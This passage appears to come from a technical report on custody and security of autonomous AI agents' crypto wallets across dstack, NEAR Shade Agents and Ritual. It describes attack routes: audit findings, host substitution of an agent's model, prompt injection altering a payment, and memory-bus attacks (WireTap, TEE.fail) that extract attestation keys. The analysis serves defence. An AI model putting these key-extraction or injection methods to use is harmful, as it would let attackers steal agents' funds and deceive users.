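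Whoever controls KmsAuth has even wider power. The key service reads an application's compose hash from a register that dstack's operating system fills in. If KmsAuth approved a malicious version of that operating system, that version could record any agent's compose hash and receive that agent's keys. Zhou and colleagues say that several people must sign to approve changes to the operating system or the key service. Phala tells developers that a new compose hash can get past the key service only if their own wallet, multisig or voting contract signs, which is true only while the people who control KmsAuth are honest and careful.

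### What the auditors found

Two zkSecurity consultants examined parts of dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They reviewed the software that handles attestation and keys inside the virtual machine, the disk encryption tool, and the files from which Phala builds its operating system. They did not review the key service in depth and recommended a separate audit of it. The governance contracts were also out of scope. The audit therefore provides little evidence about the security of the root key or the approval lists.

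zkSecurity reported 14 findings: one of high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational. The high-severity finding concerned the virtual firmware, the first code to run when the machine starts. Phala had built it in a configuration that trusts the host's virtual machine software, although the point of the system is that nobody should have to trust the host. Phala switched to the configuration designed for an untrusted host.

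Several other findings show how an attacker could have got round the approval list:

- In the setup described in dstack's own instructions for testing, the key service did not check the compose hash at all. A malicious host could have added a start-up script with full privileges, received the agent's long-term keys, and sent them out. Phala responded by extending its documentation.
- A configuration file can name its program by a label such as "latest" instead of by hash. Anyone who controls the store that holds the program can then replace it, and the compose hash and the quote stay the same. Phala agreed to tell developers that they must name programs by hash in production.
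- The developer's secret settings reach the agent in encrypted form but without a signature. The host can obtain the public encryption key and substitute settings of its own, though only for the variables that the configuration file permits. Phala expanded its documentation and said it planned to add authentication.
- The software that checks quotes did not consult Intel's lists of revoked certificates, so it would have accepted a machine whose key Intel knew to be compromised. Phala added the check.

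The finding about labels contradicts a promise in Phala's documentation that "You cannot sneak a new image under an old allowlisted hash." The promise holds if the developer edits the label, because that changes the configuration file, but fails if someone changes the program behind an unchanged label. By substituting settings, the host could also steer an agent's decisions without obtaining any key. If the permitted variables include the address of the agent's model provider, the host could send the agent's questions to a model that the host controls.

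zkSecurity also found that Phala had left a program in the production system that lets a host run commands inside a virtual machine. The host could not easily start it, since attaching the necessary device at launch would have changed the measurements, and the machine's configuration did not allow anyone to attach it later. The auditors called this barrier "brittle", and Phala removed the program.

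### When the developer disappears

Suppose a developer launches an agent on dstack, keeps the default settings and then vanishes. The developer's wallet still owns the agent's contract, so the agent's future depends on who has the wallet's private key.

If nobody has it, nobody can approve new code, so an operator can't use an upgrade to take the money. But nobody can fix bugs in the agent's code either, and if its only approved machine fails, no other machine can receive its keys. The agent's money is then lost with the processor, which is the problem the key service was supposed to solve. The agent would be better off if its developer had turned off the machine check before disappearing, though someone would still have to start it elsewhere and pay the bill.

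Outsiders cannot confirm that the key is lost, because on the blockchain a wallet whose owner has lost the key looks the same as one whose owner is waiting for the agent to get richer. To give up control in a way that others can check, the developer would have to transfer ownership to an address that nobody can use, much as token issuers do with their claim on a trading pool. Phala warns developers against doing this by accident, because they would "lose the ability to update the app forever". Investors who fear the developer want a guarantee that the developer has lost that ability.

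Anyone who steals the approval key has all the developer's powers. The thief can approve a version that reveals the wallet key, approve a machine to run it on, and empty the wallet, all without a waiting period. The key service cannot detect the theft, because the signature is valid. An abandoned key in an old backup is an attractive target, and a developer who has vanished will not notice that it has been stolen.

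A developer can avoid both outcomes by transferring ownership to a multisig before leaving. Lit Protocol, which makes key management tools for blockchain applications, has done this for an application on dstack, and tells users how to confirm on the blockchain that the multisig owns the contract. In Phala's example, which requires four of six signers, the agent can still receive updates after two signers disappear. If a third disappears, nobody can update it. Any four signers who collude can take the agent's money. Like the nodes in threshold sharing, signers may fail together. Phala advises drawing them from at least two organisations, but a company that employs four of the six can still act alone.

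### Recovery after missed check-ins

In March 2025, Phala and Fairblock, a company that develops threshold encryption for blockchains, published another answer to the loss of a machine. They called it a blueprint for "unruggable AI". It stores a backup of the wallet key that people can recover only after the agent falls silent:

1. The agent's enclave generates the wallet key and encrypts it for FairyRing, Fairblock's network of nodes. Decryption requires a threshold number of those nodes to cooperate.
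2. The agent regularly sends the encrypted key to a smart contract. Each submission also serves as a sign that the agent is still running.
3. If the submissions stop for longer than a set interval, the contract allows an address named in advance to request decryption. This address might belong to a voting contract or a backup administrator.
4. The FairyRing nodes decrypt the key together, without any of them seeing the whole of it. The key then goes to a new enclave or to "a designated recovery endpoint".

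The check-in is the weak point because the contract detects only that no message has arrived, not whether the machine has burned down or the host has switched it off or blocked its network connection. A host can therefore start the countdown whenever it likes. If the host is working with whoever controls the named address, they can cut off a healthy agent, wait for the interval to pass and request the key. The blueprint does not require the recovery endpoint to be an enclave, so they could receive the key on an ordinary server and spend the money. TEE_HEE's makers also arranged for people to regain control, but on a fixed date that anyone could find in the code.

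Recovery can leave two agents holding the same key even when everyone involved is honest. An agent that was only cut off from the network may still be running, and when its connection returns it can sign transactions alongside its replacement. Enough colluding FairyRing nodes could also decrypt the backup without the contract's permission and take the key, even if the agent had not missed a check-in.

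A stricter version could send the recovered key only to an enclave running approved code, not to an ordinary server. But somebody would again have to approve the code, and they could approve a version that reveals the key.

"Unruggable" therefore describes neither design well in its usual form. Phala's *Build Safe, Private & Autonomous AI Agents* promises that an agent's keys never appear in readable form outside the enclave, even to the developer, and that its code is immutable "unless the developer redeploys a new signed build". By default, the developer alone can approve that build, which defeats the promise. The word would be more accurate for an agent whose developer had verifiably given up the right to approve code and whose wallet key had no backup that people could claim, though such an agent would still depend on the root key and the people behind KmsAuth. With the Fairblock design,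 an investor would first have to find out who controls the named address and whether that person has any connection to the host. The developer decides both under the blueprint, and Phala invites developers to modify the contract as needed.

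## NEAR Shade Agents and Ritual: giving the agent an account on a blockchain

Dstack delivers an agent's wallet key to whichever machine runs approved code, so anyone who breaks into that machine gets the key. Some developers avoid this by never giving the machine a lasting key. Instead, a smart contract controls the agent's money, and a replaceable enclave sends the contract payment requests.

A reply in *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* argues for this design on the grounds that enclaves are better at running a program correctly than at keeping a secret. An attacker who can alter the program can also extract its secrets, but one who can read the secrets cannot necessarily alter the program. An agent without a private key would need only correct execution. But the contract identifies the running program from a quote that the processor signs with its own secret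 key, so the design still relies on one secret in the hardware.

The main example is Shade Agents, a framework from the developers of the NEAR blockchain. The launch announcement, NEAR's *Shade Agents*, called them the first truly autonomous AI agents. The developers released a redesign in February 2026 (NEAR's *Shade Agent Framework 2.0*, 2026) but stopped maintaining the framework on 19 April. NEAR now tells developers not to use it. The code remains public, but according to NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)*, teams that use it must fix any problems themselves.

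### Registering a worker

Each time a worker's enclave starts, it generates a new private key and derives a NEAR account from it. The worker uses this account only to call the agent's contract. NEAR's *Terminology* tells developers to tie all of the agent's assets and records to the contract, because the worker's key disappears at the next restart.

NEAR's *Agent Contract* describes how a worker gets permission to act:

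1. The worker obtains a quote with its NEAR account name in the field for the program's own data. Nobody can then use the quote to register a different account.
2. The worker sends the quote to the contract, with a deposit of 0.00486 NEAR (the blockchain's currency) to pay for storing its record.
3. The contract verifies the quote. It compares six hashes, which cover the firmware, virtual hardware, kernel, system image, key provider and application, with a list that the contract's owner has approved. It also checks the processor's identifier against a list of approved machines.
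4. If everything matches, the contract registers the worker until a set expiry time.

The Shade Agent contract checks quotes on the blockchain, so anyone can see which workers it has accepted and why. In dstack, the key service does this inside its own enclave.

The contract rechecks a worker's status at every request. If the registration has expired, or the owner has withdrawn approval of the code or the machine, it deletes the worker and refuses the request. The refusal comes one block later, because an error in the same block would also undo the deletion. Developers who add their own functions to the contract must include this delayed step. NEAR warns that an invalid worker can otherwise still use the function.

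There is also a test setting that turns attestation off. The contract then accepts any account on a list the owner writes, whether or not the account belongs to an enclave. Anyone thinking of trusting a Shade agent with money should first check that attestation is on.

### Signing with a key that no worker holds

A contract cannot store a private key, because everything it stores is public. It doesn't need one to pay out money held on NEAR, but a payment on Ethereum or Bitcoin must be signed with one. NEAR handles this through Chain Signatures, a network of nodes that each hold a share of a signing key and sign jointly.

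A registered worker calls the contract's `request_signature` function with the hash of the transaction to be signed and a "path", a label that selects one of the agent's addresses. The contract passes the request to the signing network, whose nodes return a signature. The address depends on the contract and the path but not on the worker, so a replacement worker can spend the same money.

In the standard contract, any registered worker can request a signature by itself, so running ten workers gives an attacker ten machines to try. The launch announcement says that a group of workers can "collectively control the same key", but the contract does not require them to agree. A developer who wanted several workers to approve each payment would have to add that rule.

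Shade agents run on dstack but do not use Phala's key service, so a leak of its root key would not expose their money. They depend instead on the signing nodes, which could sign any transaction without the contract's approval if enough of them colluded. NEAR names the contract that passes requests to these nodes, but does not say how many nodes there are or how many must cooperate to sign. Investors would need both figures, and the names of the companies that run the nodes, to judge how likely collusion is.

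### When a worker disappears

If a host switches off a worker, the money in the agent's account stays there. The worker's temporary key is lost, its registration eventually expires, and another enclave running the same code can register and take over. Anything the worker saved only on its own machine is lost, which may include the agent's memory and access to any money in the worker's own account.

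Somebody still has to start the replacement, but by default anyone can. The contract accepts every worker that runs approved code on an approved machine, and NEAR's tools approve all the machines in Phala's cloud service. (NEAR lists machines individually because attackers with physical access have broken enclaves.) A Shade agent can therefore survive the loss of a machine without its developer's help, whereas a dstack agent with default settings can run only on the machine where it started. Two workers can also run at once, and they could pay the same bill twice unless the contract records which bills have been paid.

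If anyone can run a worker, a stranger can steer the agent, because whoever starts a worker fills in its permitted settings. If these include the model's address, the stranger could substitute their own model, as a malicious host could on dstack. NEAR suggests that developers restrict registration to listed accounts, require proof of a shared secret, or allow only one worker per contract. Under either of the first two rules, someone decides who may run the agent, and that person can also refuse to let it restart.

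The contract's owner has much the same power as the owner of a dstack application. NEAR recommends that the owner be a multisig and leave the old version approved for about a week after approving a new one, so that people running workers have time to update. But an owner who approves a malicious version can start a worker with it and request a signature. Anyone with a full-access key to the contract's account can also replace the contract, including its checks. Investors would therefore need evidence that the developers have deleted all such keys.

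The owner can also stop the agent by withdrawing approval of its code. No worker can then request a signature, and the money stays frozen until the owner approves another version. Removing a single worker is not enough, because it can register again with a valid quote.

### Ritual's two kinds of agent

Ritual is building a blockchain that supports agents as a basic function. Some of its nodes, called executors, use enclaves to run language models and other programs that would be too slow or unpredictable for every node to repeat. Ritual's documentation describes two kinds of agent.

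A "sovereign agent" is a contract that schedules its own next run. At the scheduled block, the network calls the contract, and an executor starts a program such as Claude Code inside an enclave. The executor later returns the result to the contract, which can act on it. In Ritual's example, the contract runs every 50 blocks, or about every 17 seconds, and pays for each run from a prepaid balance. This is close to NEAR's design because the contract persists while the enclave does one job at a time.

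A "persistent agent" runs continuously in an enclave and saves encrypted copies of its memory to outside storage, such as Google's cloud. About every 35 seconds, it records on the blockchain where its latest copy is stored. If it misses these check-ins for about 70 seconds, the network marks it as failed and has another executor restore it from that copy. As in the Fairblock design, an agent that has only lost its connection may still be running, with the same key, when its replacement starts. *AUTONOME*, from another blockchain company, AltLayer, describes a more modest scheme. Independent operators check an agent's status and publish the result, so users learn of a failure, whereas Ritual's network is supposed to repair it.

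Ritual claims of both kinds of agent, "To kill it, you'd have to take the entire network down." According to the same documentation, a sovereign agent stops at its final scheduled block or when its money runs out, and a persistent agent needs at least 0.1 RITUAL, the network's currency, to stay registered. The storage company could also delete a persistent agent's saved memory. In its essay on enclaves, Ritual says that the network must be able to revoke compromised software, since "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system." Whoever has that power could presumably stop an agent that runs on the revoked software.

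### "Minted, held, and used"

Ritual wants an agent's keys to be "minted, held, and used inside attested workloads", meaning they should exist only in enclaves whose software outsiders can check. Ritual would call an agent that used its developer's wallet a "puppet", because the developer could sign in its name or cut off its money.

An executor's enclave computes the key from the owner's blockchain address and an index number, so another executor can compute the same key and take over. Both inputs are public, so the calculation must also include a secret. That secret would probably be as valuable to an attacker as dstack's root key.

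The link to the owner's address is another possible weakness. An owner writes an agent's instructions, which Ritual calls its "soul", and might start a second agent with the same address and index but different instructions. Unless the network prevents this, the second agent would have the first one's key, and the owner could tell it to empty the first agent's wallet without ever seeing the key.

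### Computation "to keep, not merely rent"

Ritual also wants agents to have what it calls computational sovereignty. An agent that relies on a commercial model loses access to it if the company closes the agent's account. Ritual argues that an agent should instead run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in an enclave, so that its ability to reason doesn't depend on such an account.

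According to Ritual's website, the agent rents its computer, choosing among competing suppliers of protected machines, and it pays with its own money and can move if its supplier shuts down. No company can withdraw the agent's access to its model, provided that some executor still has the hardware and is willing to run the model.

Ritual's documentation lists one such model, GLM-4.7, which runs on the network's own enclaves. But when setting up a persistent agent, the developer chooses among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Gemini, xAI and OpenRouter, and supplies an account key for that service. An agent set up this way depends on an outside provider in the way that Ritual's essay criticises.

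The documentation describes a test network, with free coins and published contract addresses, and lists four agent programs as active. The examples on Ritual's website are recorded demonstrations. The company writes in its essay that the network will "eventually" let more people host executors without permission. Until then, the promise that no single company can switch an agent off depends on who runs the existing executors and who admits new ones.

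### One payment from decision to signature

Suppose a Shade agent owes a data supplier 0.1 ether on Ethereum.

1. The worker sends the invoice to a language model and asks what to do. The model's supplier can refuse to answer, or return a different amount or recipient. Whoever wrote the invoice can attempt the same change with a prompt injection.
2. The worker's program turns the answer into a request and signs it with the temporary key. A developer who hid a malicious instruction in the program could redirect the payment here. The host cannot alter the signed request but can cut the network connection. The worker also has to pay NEAR's transaction fees. In the example code from NearDeFi, which publishes the framework's software, the operator supplies a "sponsor" account and its private key, presumably for this purpose, so an operator could stop the worker by emptying that account.
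3. NEAR's validators, the computers that add blocks to the chain, run the contract's checks. They can delay the request, and a large enough group of dishonest validators could accept a worker that the contract should have rejected. The contract's owner can block the payment by withdrawing approval of the code.
4. The signing nodes produce the signature. If too few respond, the payment stops. If enough collude, they can sign a payment to themselves, even if the worker asked for nothing.
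5. The worker adds the signature to the transaction and sends it to Ethereum. Nobody can now change the amount or the recipient, because the signature would no longer match. Ethereum's validators can still delay the transaction, and the host can stop the worker from sending it.

The first step is the easiest to attack. An attacker can use prompt injection without breaking a processor or relying on collusion, and every later check still passes because the request really does come from a genuine worker.

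A payment by one of Ritual's sovereign agents depends on executors and validators. An executor runs the agent program. If the agent uses GLM-4.7, an executor also runs the model, so no outside model company is involved. The executor's answer returns to the agent's contract through a delivery contract. Ritual warns developers to check that results come from the delivery contract, because otherwise anyone can send the agent a false answer. Ritual also assumes that dishonest validators hold less than a third of the stake, the money that validators deposit as security. A block needs votes from more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of it could halt every payment by not voting.

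Ritual's design also allows a contract to act on an answer before the slower mathematical proofs are ready. If a later proof shows the answer was false, the executor loses a deposit, but any payment the contract made stands. An executor that can break its own enclave would therefore profit from cheating whenever the payment is worth more than the deposit.

### Unlimited and limited signing

NEAR notes that its quickstart template lets a worker get a signature for any transaction. A thief who copies the worker's temporary key can do the same until the registration expires or the owner intervenes. Because a single request can empty the account, an expiry time does little good without a spending limit.

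The contract cannot apply a limit if it receives only a hash, since a hash does not reveal the amount or the recipient. NEAR therefore recommends that the worker send those details and the contract build the transaction. The contract can then refuse a forbidden payment before asking for a signature. The developer also has to make the general `request_signature` function private, or a worker could call it directly and avoid the limit.

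Suppose an agent has 10 ether. A cap of 0.2 ether per payment barely slows a thief, who can quickly make 50 payments. Adding a cap of 0.5 ether per day means that emptying the account takes 20 days, and an owner who notices on the third day has lost at most 1.5 ether. A list of permitted recipients could prevent the theft, unless the thief controls one of the addresses on it.

The contract applies all three limits below outside the worker, so they restrict even an attacker who has copied a worker's key, steered its decisions or got a malicious version approved. The limits differ in what the attacker can still do and in how much freedom the agent loses.

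| Limit | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily spending cap | Emptying the account at once | Take the full amount each day | The agent cannot make a large purchase or move all its money in an emergency |
| Permitted recipients | Payments to the attacker's own address | Overpay a permitted recipient | The agent needs permission to pay a new supplier, including a new host |
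| Permitted contracts and functions | Plain transfers out of the account | Make bad trades on a permitted exchange | The agent cannot use a new service without permission |

None of these limits protects an agent's Twitter account or mailbox, which remain open to capture through their recovery procedures.

A spending limit can reduce a loss without detecting its cause. Rampart, a project on Ritual's network, points out that such limits "can't tell why a transfer happens", so a manipulated agent can pass every threshold that an honest one would. Rampart still uses limits. Its contract holds the money and checks each payment the agent proposes. The policy shown in Rampart's *Live Vault* includes caps per transaction and per day, a list of permitted recipients and a "circuit breaker". It also limits slippage, the gap between the expected and actual price of a trade. This would make it harder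 to drain an agent through bad trades on a permitted exchange.

The limits work only while the money stays under the contract's control. A persistent agent on Ritual has a wallet with an ordinary key, and anyone with that key can spend the whole balance. The signing nodes could also collude to bypass the limits on money that a Shade agent holds on other blockchains.

*TEE hardened autonomous agent wallet with Simplicity pre execution* (2026), a proposal for Bitcoin, puts the limits inside an enclave instead. An untrusted agent drafts a payment, and a separate "Guardian" enclave checks it against programmed rules before signing. This would protect against a steered agent, because the agent never has the key. But an attacker who extracted the Guardian's key could ignore the rules, whereas an attacker who breaks into a Shade worker still has to satisfy the contract.

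Somebody may also need to change the limits. If the owner can raise the daily cap or add a recipient at will, the limits protect the agent from thieves but not from its owner. If the agent can change them, an attacker who steers it can have it remove them before taking the money. If nobody can change them, the owner cannot use them to take the money, but the agent may be unable to pay a new host if its only permitted one closes. TON, another blockchain, has an unaudited preview called *Agentic wallet contracts*, in which the wallet records the user as owner and the agent as operator. TON calls this self-custody, referring to the user's control of the money, not the agent's.

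## WireTap and TEE.fail: extracting secrets from the hardware

TEE_HEE, dstack, Shade Agents and Ritual all rely on a processor to protect the secret key that signs its quotes. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. Someone with physical access to the machine can use such attacks to read an agent's wallet key, or to forge a quote for an agent that is not running in an enclave.

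### Equal data, equal ciphertext

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. All three attacks put a small device, an interposer, on this path. The device sees only encrypted data, and nobody has broken the cipher itself. The weakness is in how server processors use it:

`ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, data)`

The memory encryption is deterministic, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. An observer cannot decrypt it but can see that the same value was written again.

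Suppose an agent stores its decision on each invoice, "pay" or "refuse", at the same memory address. The observer sees one ciphertext whenever a payment later appears on the blockchain, and a different one whenever no payment follows. After a few invoices, the observer can read each new decision as soon as the agent writes it.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrate that the method also works on signing keys. To sign a message with ECDSA, the type of signature used in Ethereum wallets and Intel's quotes, a program picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on a curve by it. To save time, the program first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, using the table entry for each piece. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 steps. The observer builds a dictionary of the ciphertexts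 that stand for the entries and recovers k by noting which one the program uses at each step.

Anyone who knows k can work out the private key d. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and anyone with the message can compute its hash, h. The rest is arithmetic modulo a known prime:

`d = (s × k − h) / r`

Chuang and colleagues therefore needed to watch the machine sign only one quote.

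Cryptographic programmers guard against observers who time a program or track which addresses it uses. They write "constant-time" code, which takes the same time and follows the same path whatever the key is. This did not stop the attack, because the values themselves revealed the key. On an AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

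Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by mixing in a value that changed with every write, so the same data produced different ciphertexts. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The larger limit also made it practical to protect a whole virtual machine with an agent inside it.

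### The three attacks

The attacks target two generations of memory modules, DDR4 and the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys, in about 15 minutes; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

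Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack in which the interposer changes what the processor reads and writes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven said the device cost less than 50 euros and that limited physical access to the motherboard was enough.

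Members of the same team had published a related attack in 2024, BadRAM, which made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. AMD responded with a check for such duplicates when the machine starts, and Asad and colleagues say that the attestation report records whether the check ran. Battering RAM evades the check because its interposer begins redirecting addresses only after start-up.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records what crosses the bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* says its interposer can be made from second-hand electronics. The researchers used the key they extracted to forge SGX quotes that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against the blockchain networks Secret Network, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE.

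The WireTap team then extended the method to DDR5 and Intel TDX, which TEE_HEE and dstack use. Blockchain projects had often argued that physical attacks were too expensive to worry about, and earlier research had estimated the equipment cost at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could carry out the attack for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system, which a host already has.

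The Intel machines the researchers attacked had every security update, and Intel's service rated them "UpToDate", its highest level. The researchers extracted the key that Intel certifies for each platform, which let them certify their own attestation keys. They could then use an unprotected computer to sign a quote containing any measurements. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by an engineer at Ritual, they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification as UpToDate.

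The result on AMD was narrower. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine but did not report extracting the key that signs attestation reports. The attack worked despite Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors that keeps the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not hide traffic on the memory bus.

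### Dstack, Nvidia and Secret Network

Chuang and colleagues used their forged quotes against dstack and concluded that the attack breaks TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on it. They demonstrated this by getting two applications, one for hosting programmers' notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, to pass attestation while running with no hardware protection.

The attack also undermined Nvidia's attestation, which is supposed to show that a model runs on a protected graphics processor. Without breaking the Nvidia chip, the researchers took a genuine attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer and presented it as their own. An agent whose model supposedly runs on such a processor could therefore be exposed, as TEE_HEE was, to a host who writes the replies by hand.

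TEE.fail describes dstack applications that pass attestation while running without hardware protection, but it does not report obtaining any application's keys from dstack's key service. The service's design suggests how someone might try to get them. The approved compose hashes are public on the blockchain, so an attacker can copy one into a forged quote.

Researchers obtained keys from Secret Network in two ways. The network runs contracts on private data, and all of its validators share one master key, which they keep in enclaves. The WireTap team joined its test network with a forged quote, and the network sent them its "consensus seed", the secret shared by its nodes. The TEE.fail researchers read a node's private key directly from its enclave, without forging a quote, and used it to get the master key. Better verification of quotes would have stopped only the WireTap approach.

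TEE.fail also demonstrates an attack on a test copy of BuilderNet, a Flashbots system that assembles Ethereum blocks. It shows that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. On another test network, Automata's contracts, which verify Intel quotes on blockchains, accepted a forged quote. Projects that rely on Automata include ElizaOS, a framework for building agents.

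### How an agent loses its key

A host can steal an agent's key from the machine that runs it. The agent's code and measurement stay the same, its quote is still genuine, and nothing appears on the blockchain until the attacker moves the money. If TEE_HEE's host had been able to do this, it could have taken both the wallet key and the Twitter password during the seven days when nobody was supposed to have them. Multisig signers who review every new version of an agent's code would not notice the theft either, because the attacker doesn't need to change the code.

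An attacker who can forge a quote does not need physical access to the agent's machine. The attacker can buy another server, extract its Intel key, and present that server as a new machine for the agent. Whether this works on dstack depends on the list of approved machines. Intel's certificate ties the extracted key to its processor, so a forged quote still identifies that processor. With dstack's default list of one machine, a key service that checks the processor's identifier will refuse the attacker's server.

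If the developer has turned off the machine check, the governance contract can't distinguish the forger from an honest new host. Turning off the check lets an agent outlive its host, but it also lets a forger anywhere in the world request the wallet key. A fake key service node would be worse, because it could receive the root key.

A key thief can take less from a Shade agent because its worker has only a temporary key. Someone who registers a false worker with a forged quote from an approved processor can still ask the contract for payments, but any spending cap in the contract also limits those payments.

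The Ritual engineer points out that running the same program with several operators guards against false results, because one honest operator can expose them, but each additional operator with a copy of a secret is another person who could leak it. Threshold sharing would reduce this risk. Phala says that key rotation limits the damage from a broken enclave, though rotation helps a wallet less than a disk.

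Forged quotes can also deceive an agent's followers. A developer could run an agent on an ordinary computer, keep all the passwords, and publish a quote that appears to prove that only the agent has them. Followers would have no more real assurance of the agent's independence than Truth Terminal's followers had, but the forged quote could make them believe they did. Nobody has shown that TEE_HEE's makers did this, and they launched the agent a year before TEE.fail appeared.

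### Hosts, insiders and governments

The host is in the best position to attack because it has the machine and controls the operating system. On a network that admits anyone with a valid quote, an attacker can become a host by buying a server. The attacker may be the agent's own operator. A developer who cannot read an agent's wallet key on a rented server could move the agent to a machine at home and read the key there, if the governance contract allows the move. On dstack, the developer controls that contract by default.

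A data-centre employee would find the attack harder. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. The employee would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and retrieve the results without a colleague noticing. A technician who can reach the memory modules may not control the server's software. These obstacles could be much weaker at a small hosting company, where one person may manage both hardware and software.

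The same essay suggests that US authorities might not need an interposer because they could use national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. According to the essay, the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A cloud company could capture the data entering and leaving an enclave, and a chipmaker could supply the keys. The engineer calls the idea that Intel and AMD keep those keys speculative. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) partly supports the idea, stating that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it.

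The legal side of this argument is weaker. A demand for records probably could not force a company to hand over signing keys or attack its own machines, so a government would likely need a different kind of order. Wombatech (2025) says it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to break their own enclaves. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argued that its real purpose is to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". On that view, an agent in a large data centre has useful but uncertain protection from a government.

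### The chipmakers' reply

Neither Intel nor AMD has promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the attack, maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, so those processors will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

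Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm AMD was right to exclude physical attacks from its promises. Intel and AMD warned customers about this, and the exclusion is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A company that rents servers from Google has a contract, knows where its machines are, and can sue if Google's staff tamper with them.

Agent developers adopted the same processors for a purpose the hardware did not suit. An "unruggable" agent is supposed to be safe from whoever runs it, and that person may well keep the server at home. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that participants in blockchain systems are often anonymous competitors with no contract between them. They cannot rely on lawsuits to protect them from the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

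### Proving who has the machine

Since nobody can repair the processors, networks have turned to custody endorsements to keep attackers from getting physical access to them. A simple version is a list of approved processors, like the one in a Shade Agent contract, though somebody still has to decide which processors to approve.

Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a server's owner signs a statement that it owns the processor with a given identifier. Every quote from that machine includes the identifier, so a checker can compare it with the one in the statement. When the owner sells or scraps the server, it performs a factory reset, which creates a new identifier, so the old statement no longer applies. A small hosting company can sign such statements just as Google can, if users trust it. The Ritual engineer wrote that the software was not yet available, but by September 2026 Sakurai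 reported that Intel was distributing it. The endorsement covers only Intel's processors.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance deals with machines whose owners cannot or will not sign. Its member organisations verify in person that a given processor is in a given provider's hands. They keep a shared register, and a majority must approve each addition. Secret Network, NEAR, Oasis and the privacy network Nillion announced that they would work on it together, and Phala also takes part. According to the Ritual engineer, smart contracts could not yet read the register, and visiting every machine in person would not scale.

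The method in *Proof of Cloud* relies less on visits. It pairs the agent's quote with a report from a security module in the same server. An attacker might run the agent in a basement and forward the checker's questions to a module in a real data centre. To prevent this, the agent's quote includes a hash of the module's public key, and the module can use its private key only if its own server started with approved software. This also gives the checker evidence about the host's software, which Intel's ownership statement does not. Sakurai objects that the module adds its own weaknesses and takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report.

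Sakurai's alternative, TEE Anchor, uses ordinary digital certificates. An organisation records the identifier of each of its processors in a certificate and signs it. The checker verifies the quote as usual, then confirms that the identifier in the quote matches the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds. The method works with Intel and AMD processors and, in an emulator, with a design from Arm that was not yet on sale. Each organisation decides which machines to certify and can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

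All these methods offer limited protection against stolen keys. A checker with a list of approved processors will reject quotes forged with a key from a server in a basement, because they carry that server's identifier. But one break-in at an approved data centre could be enough for an attacker to steal a key and forge quotes that carry an approved identifier. Unless the method also requires a fresh report from a security module, the attacker can use these quotes from anywhere until someone notices and removes the processor from the list.

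The protection also has to cover the machine's whole life. Flashbots warns that a stolen server keeps its identifier if the thief restarts it without a factory reset, and that a dishonest provider could pass approved machines to an attacker. Sakurai assumes that the organisation's own machines are physically safe and makes the organisation responsible for where it buys them. TEE Anchor's certificates can prove that a company has claimed a server, but not that the company guards it competently.

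### From open networks to approved hosts

The WireTap researchers advised networks to stop letting anyone with a valid quote join as a trusted node. The Ritual engineer later found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a node or had begun to.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence. It covers only networks that responded publicly, so others may have carried on as before. Its author works for Ritual, which is building a network of this type, though he or she openly acknowledges that the same problems apply to Ritual.

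The restrictions vary widely. BuilderNet had always chosen its operators and restricts them by network address. Secret Network lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are in its cloud. Other machines must be on a list or be approved by a vote. Marlin Oyster, a marketplace for protected computing, says that anyone can become an operator on Amazon's Nitro system, where Amazon signs each attestation. A stranger can therefore still join Secret Network by renting a machine from Microsoft, or Marlin by renting one from Amazon.

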